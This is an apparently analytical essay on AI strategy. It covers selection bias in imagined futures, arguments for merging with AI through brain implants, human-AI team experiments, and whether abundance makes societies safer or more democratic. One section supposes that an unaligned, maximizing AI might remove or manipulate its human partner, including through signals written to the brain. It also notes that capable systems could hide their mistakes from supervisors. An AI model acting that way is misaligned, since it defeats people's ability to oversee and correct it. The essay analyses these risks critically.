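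Selection can hide a real cause as well as suggest a false one. Geddes imagines that in the sixteenth century every state that failed to adopt some military innovation was conquered. All the states left in the eighteenth century would have the innovation, and a comparison among them would show no benefit from it. Waldner and Smith point out in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* that even data on every existing country can mislead in this way if the factor under study affects which countries survive. When all the survivors share a trait, studying them alone can't show whether it helped them survive.

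### When the successful cases are imaginary

Geddes could correct the theory about labour because she could look up real countries that had grown slowly. In AI strategy the successful cases are imagined, so the correlation between a feature and success comes from the arguer's own model. Someone who believes that merging with AI protects people will tend to picture good futures in which people have merged and bad ones in which they haven't. Using that pattern as evidence for the belief is circular. Picturing a hundred more futures wouldn't fix this, just as filling another cabinet with the same kind of material wouldn't have helped Collins and Porras. Agreement between many people would count for more if they had formed their pictures independently, but people who work on AI strategy have often read the same essays and novels. Imagined futures are still useful for finding out what someone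 assumes, so that others can question it, but they can't provide unexpected counterexamples as Geddes's larger sample did.

### Governments that copy the look of working institutions

In the studies so far, researchers mostly looked back at successes. Governments have also tried to produce the traits of success on purpose, which is closer to what a strategist proposes to do. *Building State Capability* (2017), by Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, describes one way this fails, called isomorphic mimicry, in which a government adopts the visible forms of institutions that work elsewhere without acquiring their function. Such a government is like a harmless snake with the colours of a venomous one. For instance, a country may pass a model anti-corruption law and open an agency to enforce it while officials go on taking bribes.

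This kind of mimicry can last because it brings rewards. Foreign donors can check whether a law exists much more easily than whether anyone obeys it. A government that passes the law may get its next loan, and its officials can point to the law when critics complain. The problem the law was meant to solve then becomes harder to fix because it appears to have been dealt with.

A field experiment in Delhi shows how far a licensing system can fall short of its purpose despite having the same formal rules as one that works. Marianne Bertrand and colleagues followed some 800 people who wanted a driving licence (*Obtaining a Driver's License in India*, 2007). On paper, Delhi required applicants to pass a driving test, as places with safer roads do. In practice, more than half of those who got a licence without the researchers' help had never taken the official test, and more than half could not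 pass an independent one. Many had paid an agent to get round the procedure.

The researchers also offered one randomly chosen group a bonus for getting a licence quickly and gave another group free driving lessons. Both groups obtained more licences than people who received neither, so both programmes would have seemed to work if judged by the number of licences. But the bonus led more people to get a licence without knowing how to drive. In the previous section's terms, the bonus acted on the measure, while the lessons acted on a shared cause of the measure and the goal.

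Random assignment makes this strong evidence about how the bonus affected applicants in Delhi. It can't show why the licensing system didn't do its job, or how often copied institutions fail. The wider argument about mimicry depends more on case studies, and collecting only failed reforms would have the same defect as collecting only excellent companies. Copying sometimes works, as it did when Japan modelled its navy, police and postal service on European ones in the late nineteenth century.

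The lesson for AI strategy is therefore limited, but unlike the lessons from studies of companies and fast-growing countries, it concerns deliberate action. People rewarded for producing a feature may produce only the part that others can see. States under pressure to coordinate on AI could sign an agreement without inspections, and companies could set up safety boards with no power to stop a product. Even if every signatory kept an agreement, it might not have changed their behavior, because states often sign treaties they already intended to follow.

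## Merging with AI: the argument, the devices and the experiments on human-AI teams

In some imagined good futures, people merge with AI, and two companies are trying to bring that about. Elon Musk's Neuralink implants electrodes in people's brains, and Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, hopes to reach the brain with ultrasound. Either could help patients a great deal without making AI any safer. Whether merging is also a strategy for reaching a good future depends on how it would help us get there.

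### What the advocates claim

Musk makes the clearest causal claim. Tim Urban, a blogger who interviewed Musk, set out Musk's reasoning in *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future* (Wait But Why, 2017). People send information to computers very slowly, such as by typing on a phone with two thumbs. Musk argued that people would be too slow for AI to communicate with, so it would become separate from them, and that the more separate it became, "the more likely it is to turn on us". He thought a fast enough connection would make the AI part of the person. The AI would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system, which Urban associates with anger, fear and hunger.

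Musk proposes merging with AI as a safety measure. He argues that more bandwidth, the rate at which information passes between brain and machine, would integrate people more closely with AI, and that closer integration would make AI less likely to turn on them. It is hard to see why integration would have that effect, since two parties can exchange more messages over a faster connection and still want different things.

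The comparison with the limbic system makes this worse. In the same post, Urban describes how a brain interface could settle conflicts between the cortex and the limbic system, and he quotes the writer Ramez Naam imagining a device that turns down sugar cravings on command. If AI stood to the cortex as the cortex stands to the limbic system, the more intelligent AI could turn down people's own wishes the way Naam's device turns down cravings.

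Urban also suggested to Musk that even with an interface to the whole brain, a person would still think far more slowly than a computer. Musk agreed that more bandwidth wouldn't solve everything but called it "directionally correct" and asked why anyone would go in another direction. His answer works only if merging somewhat more with AI makes people somewhat safer, and giving an unaligned system access to the brain could make them less safe.

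Urban adds that nobody could easily do harm on a mass scale if millions of people each controlled a little of the world's AI. This is an argument for decentralization, which people could achieve without implants.

Altman's *The Merge* (2017) is mostly a forecast. He thinks the merge has already started, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel, and that it probably cannot be stopped. He also calls a merge the best case, arguing that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so people should want a single team whose members care about one another's well-being. But if AI systems cared about people's well-being, people would have much less to fear from them even as a separate team. Altman's picture is safe because of this care, and the essay doesn't explain how merging would produce it.

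Altman counts becoming close friends with a chatbot as a form of merging, so it is hard to say what a programme to bring about the merge would involve. His examples of the merge so far are also discouraging. He describes algorithms he found very hard to resist and says he was becoming addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to stop.

When Merge Labs launched in January 2026, its backers did not present it as a safety project. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes brain-computer interfaces as a natural way for anyone to interact with AI and does not claim they would reduce AI's dangers. According to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, the company raised $252 million. Its co-founder Alex Blania said he had come to see such a device as being as important as artificial general intelligence because it would make the technology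 meaningful to people, which is a hope about living well with AI that already works.

Merge Labs wants to add proteins to neurons so that ultrasound can pick up their activity more clearly. Ultrasound can reach centimetres into the brain, while electrodes detect only the neurons near them. The company has not said how it would deliver the proteins. Core Memory presumes it would use gene therapy, but no current gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain. Blania expects the work to take many years.

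### Whether merging is more than faster interaction

In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the blogger niplav looked for a clear account of how merging would make AI go well and found none. niplav therefore considers several things that merging could mean. An AI system could show someone possible outcomes, read how desirable that person finds them, and aim for the ones rated highest. People could take over whichever part of a system is most likely to go wrong, such as its long-term planning. Or a person could have the power to overrule the system's actions.

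These versions partly answer the complaint that merging is underspecified. But they share problems that people already have when they work with AI through a keyboard. Someone who rates outcomes through an implant can still prefer an outcome that only looks good. A person who does a system's long-term planning slows it down, and being able to overrule a system is of little use to someone who can't tell what it is doing.

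The essay concludes that most proposals for merging with AI amount to faster interaction with it. A person at a keyboard can probably supervise an AI system in all the ways a person with an implant could, only more slowly. If so, the value of merging depends on how much faster an implant could make people, and on whether speed is what limits their supervision.

### How fast people can communicate

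Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology compared information rates across many human activities. They found that people remember, decide and imagine at about 10 bits per second, while their senses take in about a billion bits per second, as Scientific American reported. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A very fast typist produces about ten characters a second, or about 10 bits, because English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Zheng and Meister call the feeling that our minds are much faster than this "the Musk illusion".

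The figure counts only choices that affect the outcome of a task. Jiang's *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of a Rubik's cube. Turning one face takes delicate coordination of fingers, joints and touch, but it counts only as the choice of which face to turn. The body handles the rest without the person deciding anything.

Implants have improved quickly and are approaching ordinary human speeds. In 2017, MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* gave the record for typing by implant as 8 words a minute. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a paralysed man who averaged 56 words a minute by attempting to speak. He used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours and kept a full-time job.

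The table compares such results with what people do without implants. The Neuralink figures come from Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). The speeds for phones, conversation and the fastest speech implant come from a review, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*.

| Activity | Rate |
|---|---|
| Moving a cursor by implant, Card and colleagues | 2.9 bits per second |
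| Moving a mouse by hand | 8 to 10 bits per second |
| Moving a cursor by implant, fastest Neuralink users | over 10 bits per second |
| Typing on a phone | 36 words per minute |
| Speaking by implant, everyday use | 56 words per minute |
| Speaking by implant, record with a 1,024-word vocabulary | 78 words per minute |
| Conversation | 160 words per minute |

Paradromics' *Think Fast* advertises a much higher rate, over 200 bits per second, for the company's implant. That figure measures how much information the device can carry, and no person was choosing what to say at that speed. Jiang distinguishes between the signals a device can record, the brain states a computer can decode from them, and what a person can confirm they meant. More electrodes help with recording and decoding but may do little to help people decide faster what they want to say.

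Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that someone with an advanced Neuralink implant may communicate about as fast as someone on the phone. They could be wrong, because every existing estimate comes from people acting through their bodies, and Jiang accepts that a faster stream of plans or meanings might exist inside the brain. Musk's argument depends on such a stream, which nobody has found.

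Musk's timetable also looks too optimistic. In 2017 he expected people without disabilities to be using brain implants in about 8 to 10 years, and MIT Technology Review replied that it wasn't going to happen. The ten years end in 2027, but in January 2026 Neuralink announced that it had 21 participants, and it was still working to restore independence to people with paralysis and speech impairments.

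### A speed-up that AI can overtake

If implants doubled the speed at which people can supervise AI, niplav argues, AI that became twice as big, fast or intelligent would cancel the gain. More generally, making people k times faster offsets log₂(k) doublings of AI's ability, so a tenfold speed-up offsets about 3.3 doublings and a thousandfold one about 10. If AI's ability doubled every year, a tenfold speed-up would offset a little over three years of progress.

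Those years could be valuable if people used them to solve alignment. But implants would also help the researchers who make AI more capable. If both groups sped up equally, alignment researchers would gain no time relative to the others. An alignment-minded company could try to keep the best implants for safety researchers, but a company that hopes to sell brain interfaces to as many people as possible has little reason to.

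The argument also assumes that supervision gets harder in proportion to AI's ability. The difficulty might grow more slowly, since checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. It might also grow faster, because a more capable system can hide its mistakes better. The argument is therefore a reason to expect little from implants, but not proof that they would be useless.

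### What people add to a stronger partner

The AI limits a merged pair while it is the weaker partner, but once it passes human ability, the person becomes the bottleneck, and AI systems working alone could outcompete the pair. Nobody has tested this with implants, but researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people who work with AI in ordinary ways.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, human-AI pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better partner alone by 0.23. Pairs beat the person by 0.46 when the person was the better partner, and fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

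Vaccaro and colleagues discuss some experiments that used the same setup for several tasks, with an AI system that was 73% accurate on each. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy. People working with the AI reached 69%, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. When identifying birds, people alone were 81% accurate, and people working with the AI were 90% accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

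Their results also depended on the kind of task. Pairs fell short of the better partner by 0.27 on decisions but beat it by 0.19 when creating content such as text or images. That gain rested on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. A later experiment, *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (2026), also found a gain. Healthcare professionals rated explanations of end-of-life care, and an estimated 85% of scores were 4 or higher when doctors had revised an AI draft, compared with 65% for doctors alone and 53% for AI alone.

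Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, pairs beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, pairs were 0.35 worse than the better partner. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so they may have missed some of the agents' mistakes. But the new results resemble the old ones, though they come from almost entirely different studies.

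The experiments may have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that only 10 of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis included conditions in which participants were told the correct answers. When participants received both this feedback and the AI's explanations, human-AI pairs tended to beat the better partner by 0.30, though the uncertainty range included zero. When they received explanations without feedback, pairs did worse than the better partner by 0.31. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them may explain the gap.

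*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reports stronger evidence that human-AI pairs can work well. It analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o got 71% and a small Llama model got 39%. With either model, pairs outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone, and people improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone. People who were better at inferring what the AI knew gained more from working with it, although they did no better when answering alone.

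In a separate dataset, where people received the AI's advice and an explanation but could not reply, human-AI pairs did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. Conversation therefore seems to help, and a faster interface would allow more of it. But the people who gained from conversation had no implants, and the best of them stood out for their skill at working out what the AI knew. Getting an answer sooner through an implant would not help people decide whether to believe it.

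Medical trials suggest that a clinician working with a strong AI system can do no better than the AI alone. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), clinicians who worked with AI scored 82% or 85% on diagnosis, depending on whether they or the AI gave an opinion first. Clinicians with traditional resources scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 90%, though its lead over the pairs was small enough to be due to chance. In an earlier trial with 50 physicians, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points more than the physicians without it.

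None of these experiments involved a system that was superhuman at nearly everything. The simplest extrapolation is that people will hold AI back more as it pulls further ahead of them. But even a much stronger system might have weak spots that people could cover, and Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Because researchers need tasks whose answers they can score, these experiments also provide little evidence about problems where nobody knows the answer, which is where people would most need to supervise a superhuman system.

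The experiments also measure performance, whereas Musk's argument is about safety. People might accept worse performance to keep a human in charge, just as they accept inspections that slow down a factory. But a company whose rivals had dropped their human partners would be under pressure to do the same. Merged pairs could then survive only if governments or companies agreed to protect them, and much of the safety would come from that agreement.

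### Whether an unaligned AI would keep its human partner

Even a human-AI pair that could compete might not last, because the AI might get rid of the person. A maximizer is a system that always chooses whatever it expects to produce the most of some quantity. If its goals differ from its partner's, and the partner can interfere with its plans, it has a reason to remove the partner or the partner's ability to interfere. niplav concludes that merging can help with alignment only if the AI is already aligned or is not a maximizer.

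The essay treats AI systems as maximizers for convenience, because the mathematics of the alternatives was unsatisfactory. Real systems may not work that way, and dropping the assumption weakens the argument without defeating it. If a system accepts any plan with at least a 90% chance of success, and it has such a plan with the person in place, it has no need to look for a way around them. A maximizer would still remove the person to reach 95%, as long as the gain outweighed any loss from doing so. But if the person's objections cut the chance of success to 60%, the less demanding system would also have a reason to remove the person.

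An AI system might also need its human partner's signature, money or reputation, in which case it would do better to control the person than to remove them. People have long practice at resisting manipulation through speech but none at resisting signals sent straight to their neurons. An implant that only reads the brain would avoid this particular danger, but Musk's version must also send signals to the brain, because the AI's thoughts are supposed to feel like the person's own.

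The argument is weakest for systems that are partly aligned. An AI system that accepts correction but often misunderstands what people want has no reason to get rid of its human partner, and faster correction could prevent some harm. Merging might therefore help a little while AI systems cooperate but still need constant supervision. How much it would help depends on whether people fail to correct mistakes because they type too slowly or because they don't notice them. The team experiments suggest that noticing mistakes is the harder part.

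### Brain data and smarter researchers

Some uses of brain-computer interfaces could help with alignment without merging people with AI. Developers could record volunteers' brain activity while the volunteers judge an AI system's answers, and use the recordings in training. A thumbs-up shows only that someone approved of an answer, but a recording might also show that the person found it funny, slightly disgusting or hard to believe, which people can't easily report all at once. The recordings might help a model learn how people reach their judgements as well as what they conclude. The devices would only need to read brain activity, and ones worn outside the skull might be good enough.

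This is a better argument than Musk's because it relies on a mechanism that researchers could test cheaply. They could train one model on brain recordings and another on detailed questionnaires, then compare how well each predicts what people endorse on reflection. The model trained on questionnaires might predict better, because researchers would first have to work out which brain signals correspond to which feelings, and many of the relevant brain areas are deep and hard to record from outside.

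Jiang also points out that a decoder may detect a word that someone thought of and rejected, or an emotion they would not want to act on. A model trained on such signals could learn people's cravings along with their considered judgements.

Others propose using technology to make human researchers more intelligent, so that they can solve alignment before anyone builds superintelligence. People sometimes call this merging, but it doesn't require an AI partner. The researchers already have roughly human values, so the task is to make them more capable rather than to give capable machines the right goals. An interface might give a researcher a better memory, or let her hold 11 items in mind instead of 7. In more ambitious versions, enhanced people become so capable that nobody needs superintelligent machines.

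The proposal offers a plausible route to a good future, in which enhanced researchers help us get there, but each step is uncertain. Intelligence does not guarantee wisdom, and many very intelligent people already work on making AI more powerful. Great enhancement could also change people's values or corrupt them with power. The most immediate problem is that enhancement may take too long. Musk told Urban that he had rejected genetic enhancement because a child takes twenty years to grow up. Implants have so far mostly restored movement and speech, and none has made a healthy person a better researcher. Unless that changes quickly, enhancement can help only if AI development slows enough for it to catch up.

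After collecting these arguments, niplav raised their estimate of the value of brain-computer interface research for alignment by a factor of about 1.5. They still thought other work, such as interpreting what happens inside AI systems, was more promising.

### Where merging belongs

Merging in Musk's sense is much more like a feature of a good AI future than a strategy for reaching one. It has the best chance of helping if AI is partly aligned, but even then it would speed up communication, while people's main limitation is their ability to judge what the AI tells them. If implants that write to the brain arrive before AI is aligned, merging could make a good future less likely.

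Recording brain data and enhancing researchers might each help bring about a good future, but the case for each depends on how it would help. The idea that people in good futures will have merged with machines doesn't support either one. People who want to merge also lose little by waiting until AI has proved trustworthy. If they merge with a system and later discover that it has other goals, they may not be able to change their minds.

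## Abundance: growth models and the record of rich societies

Several heads of AI companies expect AI to make people far richer. Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and Musk has predicted a "universal high income". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, describes a possible future with enough wealth to give everyone a lifestyle "that today's billionaires would envy".

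People who call abundance a reason to develop AI may mean any of three things. They may mean that wealth is good in itself, which is hard to dispute but doesn't show how to reach a good future. They may mean that wealth would make people safer, freer or more peaceful. Or they may mean that the prospect of wealth can make governments and companies behave better now.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei expected AI to do a great deal to reduce disease and poverty but saw "no strong reason to believe" it would favour democracy and peace in the same way.

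### How wealth could buy safety

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that growth makes people safer. It starts from the hazard rate, the chance per year of a catastrophe that kills everyone or does equally permanent harm. The sum of the hazard rate over all future years is the cumulative risk, X, and the probability of never suffering such a catastrophe is e^(−X). If the hazard rate stayed at 0.1% a year, X would be infinite and catastrophe would be certain, just as someone who keeps rolling a die will eventually roll a six. Civilization has a chance of lasting survival only if the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough to keep X finite.

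In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. A civilization that develops twice as fast spends half as long at each level of technology, so it faces half the risk there. Stopping is the worst choice, because people would live with the present level of danger forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine resetting the world to 1924. Life might be safer at first, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repeats one would presumably end in disaster.

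This model gives no reason to expect that advanced technology will be safe. To supply one, they let people pay for safety:

hazard rate = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, which is also the most that people could consume, and x is the share of that maximum they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, for instance by banning a risky process or paying for pandemic monitoring. The exponent α measures how much danger new technology adds, β measures how much danger giving up consumption removes, and δ̄ is a constant that sets the scale. The model assumes β is larger than α. If α is 1 and β is 2, for example, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard rate when people consume all they can. If they instead keep their old standard of living and put all the gains into safety, the hazard rate halves.

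Whether people choose to give up consumption for safety depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being approaches a ceiling. A rich society then gains little from consuming more and has much to lose in a catastrophe, so it gives up a growing share of its potential consumption for safety. Under the best policy, the hazard rate rises while people are too poor to want to make that trade, and later falls. Civilization has some chance of lasting survival under that policy only if γ is above 1.

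Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with γ at 1.5, growth of 2% a year and a current hazard rate of 0.1% a year. The hazard rate peaks in about 25 years, and civilization has about a 65% chance of surviving for good. In the long run, people let their consumption grow by only 0.8% a year, and the hazard rate falls by 0.4% a year. If technology jumped ten years ahead today, the hazard rate would immediately rise to about 0.12%, but the chance of lasting survival would increase by about 0.7 percentage points because people would have skipped ten risky years.

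### When faster growth adds risk

The ten-year jump helps because the danger in that model comes from living with technology. Developing technology can also be dangerous, as when a laboratory runs an experiment that nobody has tried before. Going twice as fast halves the time spent at each level of technology, so the total risk stays the same if the hazard rate doubles and rises if it more than doubles. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a good policy response makes it easier for acceleration to reduce risk, but they warn that their formula exaggerates this effect. They model every safety measure as if it could guard against many experiments at once, as wastewater monitoring can, and leave out equipment that each laboratory has to buy for itself.

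Acceleration can be disastrous if safety doesn't speed up too. In one example, the hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls over time as 1/(1+t)², however fast technology grows. If technology grows as the square root of 1+t, the cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1+t)^1.5, the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival falls to zero.

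AI development may be closer to this example than to a general speed-up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each month of safety research makes every later system less dangerous. When three labs race, the period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If they all slow down so that it lasts 69 months, the probability drops to about 4%. Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario, so these figures illustrate how delay could help and don't estimate how much it would.

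If researchers learned nothing during a delay, it would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses the same kind of model and treats whether to delay as a factual question about where the hazards come from and how productive safety research is. People who care equally about survival could therefore disagree about whether to speed up.

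The growth model also has people becoming rich before they pay for safety, but much of the wealth that AI leaders promise would come from the systems that people need to make safe. That wealth would arrive too late to pay for the alignment research those systems need first. Ordinary growth avoids this problem, but at 2% a year it takes about 35 years to double people's income. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that if an AI system's values become fixed before anyone recognizes the risk, people may underestimate the danger and never pay for protection.

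### How much risk abundance is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones treats abundance as a benefit and asks how great a risk of extinction people should accept to get it. He supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year that people use it. They should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because ten is the ratio of the growth to the risk. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000, a ratio of roughly six.

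If γ is 1, the value of life rises slowly as people get richer, and they should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3. Jones made up these risk figures, so the results mainly show how sensitive the decision is to numbers nobody knows.

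Even AI that delivered infinite consumption at once would justify a one-time risk of only about 7% when γ is 2, because well-being has a ceiling. If AI raised growth to 10%, also halving the death rate would increase the acceptable risk from 5% to 29%, since the gain, like the loss, would consist of years of life. The argument for taking risks with AI is much stronger if it relies on medicine than if it relies on wealth.

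Together, the two models pose a problem for anyone who wants to use abundance as a strategy. In the growth model, γ has to be above 1 for rich people to spend enough on safety, but in Jones's model, a γ of 2 or more means that further wealth is worth very little risk. If wealth makes people more cautious, they should also be reluctant to take risks to become richer.

### Whether rich countries pay for safety

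The growth model assumes that a government weighs consumption against safety correctly. Rich societies behave somewhat as the model predicts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points out that health's share of spending has risen greatly and that research on alternative energy has grown sharply.

Spending on AI risk fits this pattern less well. US agencies generally value a life at $10 million, which implies that a person would pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1% chance of dying. Jones (2025) builds a model on this reasoning in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* In most of the scenarios he considers, the model justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even if nobody cares about future generations.

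One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. When Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount to spend came to slightly more than 8% of GDP. In about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was negligible or spending couldn't reduce it. Jones still told Gilson that the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

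If he is right, the United States is already rich enough to want far more protection than it buys, so something other than a shortage of wealth is holding it back. Carl Shulman, a researcher quoted in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, made a related objection to an early draft of the growth model, which treated policy as a single decision by all of humanity to maximize its welfare. Actual decisions come from competing states and companies, and each would still bear only part of the harm it risks if all of them were richer.

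Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. In a newer version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Above that rate, extra growth makes people richer but less safe. On their model, abundance helps reduce existential risk if most of the danger comes from living with risky technology rather than developing it, if safety advances along with everything else, and if governments turn wealth into protection. For AI, people would also need to have the wealth before the worst of the danger arrives.

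### Whether income makes countries democratic

Economists have tested a similar claim about freedom, that getting richer makes a country democratic. Many scholars concluded this because rich countries are democracies much more often than poor ones. But something in a country's past could have produced both its wealth and its democracy.

Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Income and Democracy*, examined this using country fixed effects, a method that compares each country only with itself. Switzerland may be richer and more democratic than Sudan for reasons that go back centuries. The researchers set that difference aside and tested whether each country became more democratic when it was richer than its own average. They also removed changes that affected every country at once, as the end of the Cold War might have done.

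After these adjustments, the link between income and democracy disappeared. They then tried instruments, which are factors that change a country's income but don't otherwise affect its politics. Growth among its trading partners might be one. They again found no effect. Among former European colonies, the correlation disappeared even without fixed effects once they accounted for the countries' history, as Acemoglu and colleagues had reported in a 2005 working paper. They concluded that history was a common cause of wealth and democracy, because over the past 500 years some countries had taken a path that led to both and others had not.

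However, if wealth makes countries democratic over a century or more, much of its effect will appear in the lasting differences between countries, which fixed effects discard. *Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)* argues that the approach was bound to find no significant effect, and that a small change in the estimation reveals a strong one. Cervellati, Jung and colleagues (2014), in *Income and Democracy*, confirmed the original result for the full sample, but found that higher income made former colonies less democratic and other countries more democratic, and that these effects averaged out to about zero.

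In *Income, Democracy, and the Cunning of Reason*, Treisman found that higher income was associated with more democratic government 10 to 20 years later, mostly because it led to democratization once the leader in office had fallen from power. But in the short run, faster growth helped leaders stay in office.

Treisman's result weakens the hope that AI wealth will soon make people freer. If AI multiplied incomes within a few years, it might at first help whoever was in office, and that leader might never fall if the same AI helped them stay in power. This is an extrapolation, since these studies don't cover growth anywhere near that fast. But they give little support to the idea that a government will share power because its country has become rich.

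### Wealth that doesn't depend on citizens

Oil may be a better guide to AI wealth than national income, because a government can collect oil money without the work of most of its citizens. Equatorial Guinea's income per person rose enormously after the country began producing oil in the 1990s, but many of its people stayed poor, and its president, who had seized power in 1979, kept it for decades. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it later put much of the revenue into a public fund.

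Two countries are too few to settle the matter. The political scientist Michael Ross compared many more in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and argued that oil helps authoritarian governments last. One reason he considered is that rulers with oil money don't need to tax people, so they don't have to bargain with them. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed individual countries over long periods, an approach similar to using fixed effects, and found that relying more on resources had not generally made them less democratic.

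Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm began only after the 1970s, when many governments took over oil industries that foreign companies had controlled. Until then, much of the money never reached the rulers. If they are right, the political effect of oil depends heavily on who collects the revenue.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this reasoning to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). States pay for schools and hospitals partly because educated, healthy people produce more and pay more tax. Companies pay wages because they need workers. If AI did the work, states and companies could earn more by investing in AI than in people, and a strike would no longer threaten anyone. Drago and Laine say strong institutions can resist this incentive, and they recommend spreading AI widely and strengthening democracy before the incentive takes hold.

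Some oil states give reason to doubt that rulers always follow the incentive. Several Gulf monarchies spend heavily on their citizens' health and education without needing much tax from them. But their rulers decide how much to spend, and they still need people to serve as soldiers and police. *Liberty by Design*, an online book about AI and political power, argues that automation would weaken implicit checks like this one and make seizing power both easier and more rewarding. The intelligence curse is still a forecast by analogy, since no state yet gets most of its income from AI.

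How much most people gain from abundance depends heavily on distribution. If world output rose a thousandfold and the owners of AI kept 99.9% of it, everyone else would share only as much as the whole world produces today. Moving another 1% of output from the owners to everyone else would make everyone else eleven times as rich. Abundance would let the owners give this much away at little cost to themselves, but if they chose not to, somebody would need the power to make them pay.

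### Whether expecting abundance discourages conflict

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks the prospect of abundance could help before the wealth arrives. Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, argued that rivals who expected to have a thousand times as many resources would see less point in fighting over them. A later essay of the same title explains that one side can gain only at the other's expense when resources are fixed, but both can gain enormously when the total is about to grow a thousandfold. The difference between getting 50% and 90% of that total looks small from their current position, and they could lose the whole expansion by fighting.

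Suppose two states each hold half of the world's resources, and the total will grow if they avoid conflict. One of them considers grabbing 90% of the new total, at the risk of a conflict that leaves both with what they have now. The table shows the highest risk of conflict that state should accept, assuming the grab always succeeds unless conflict breaks out.

| What the state values | Total grows by half | Total grows a thousandfold |
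|---|---|---|
| Every doubling of its resources equally | 59% | 8% |
| Every extra unit of resources equally | 71% | 44% |
| Only its share of the total | any risk | any risk |

Drexler's argument relies on the assumption in the top row and works well under it. The extra well-being from having 90% instead of 50% is the same however large the total is, but a thousandfold expansion gives a state much more to lose. The assumption fits a person's own consumption better than a company's desire for market leadership or a government's desire for military strength. Drexler concedes in the essay that a desire for power over others remains a problem. As the bottom row shows, a state that wants to dominate its rival gains nothing from an expansion that leaves their shares unchanged.

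The essay also says the decision has to be a single step. A thousandfold expansion could instead arrive as about 17 successive 50% increases. A state that considered them one at a time would face the risks in the left-hand column each time and might never act as though a thousandfold gain were at stake.

A state might also fight out of fear. If it expects a rival to use the new resources to build weapons, it may attack first even if it doesn't want a larger share. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later summary of Drexler's thinking, accepts that abundance "addresses motivation; it doesn't address security". It proposes that states also build defences that clearly work and find ways to verify what their rivals are doing.

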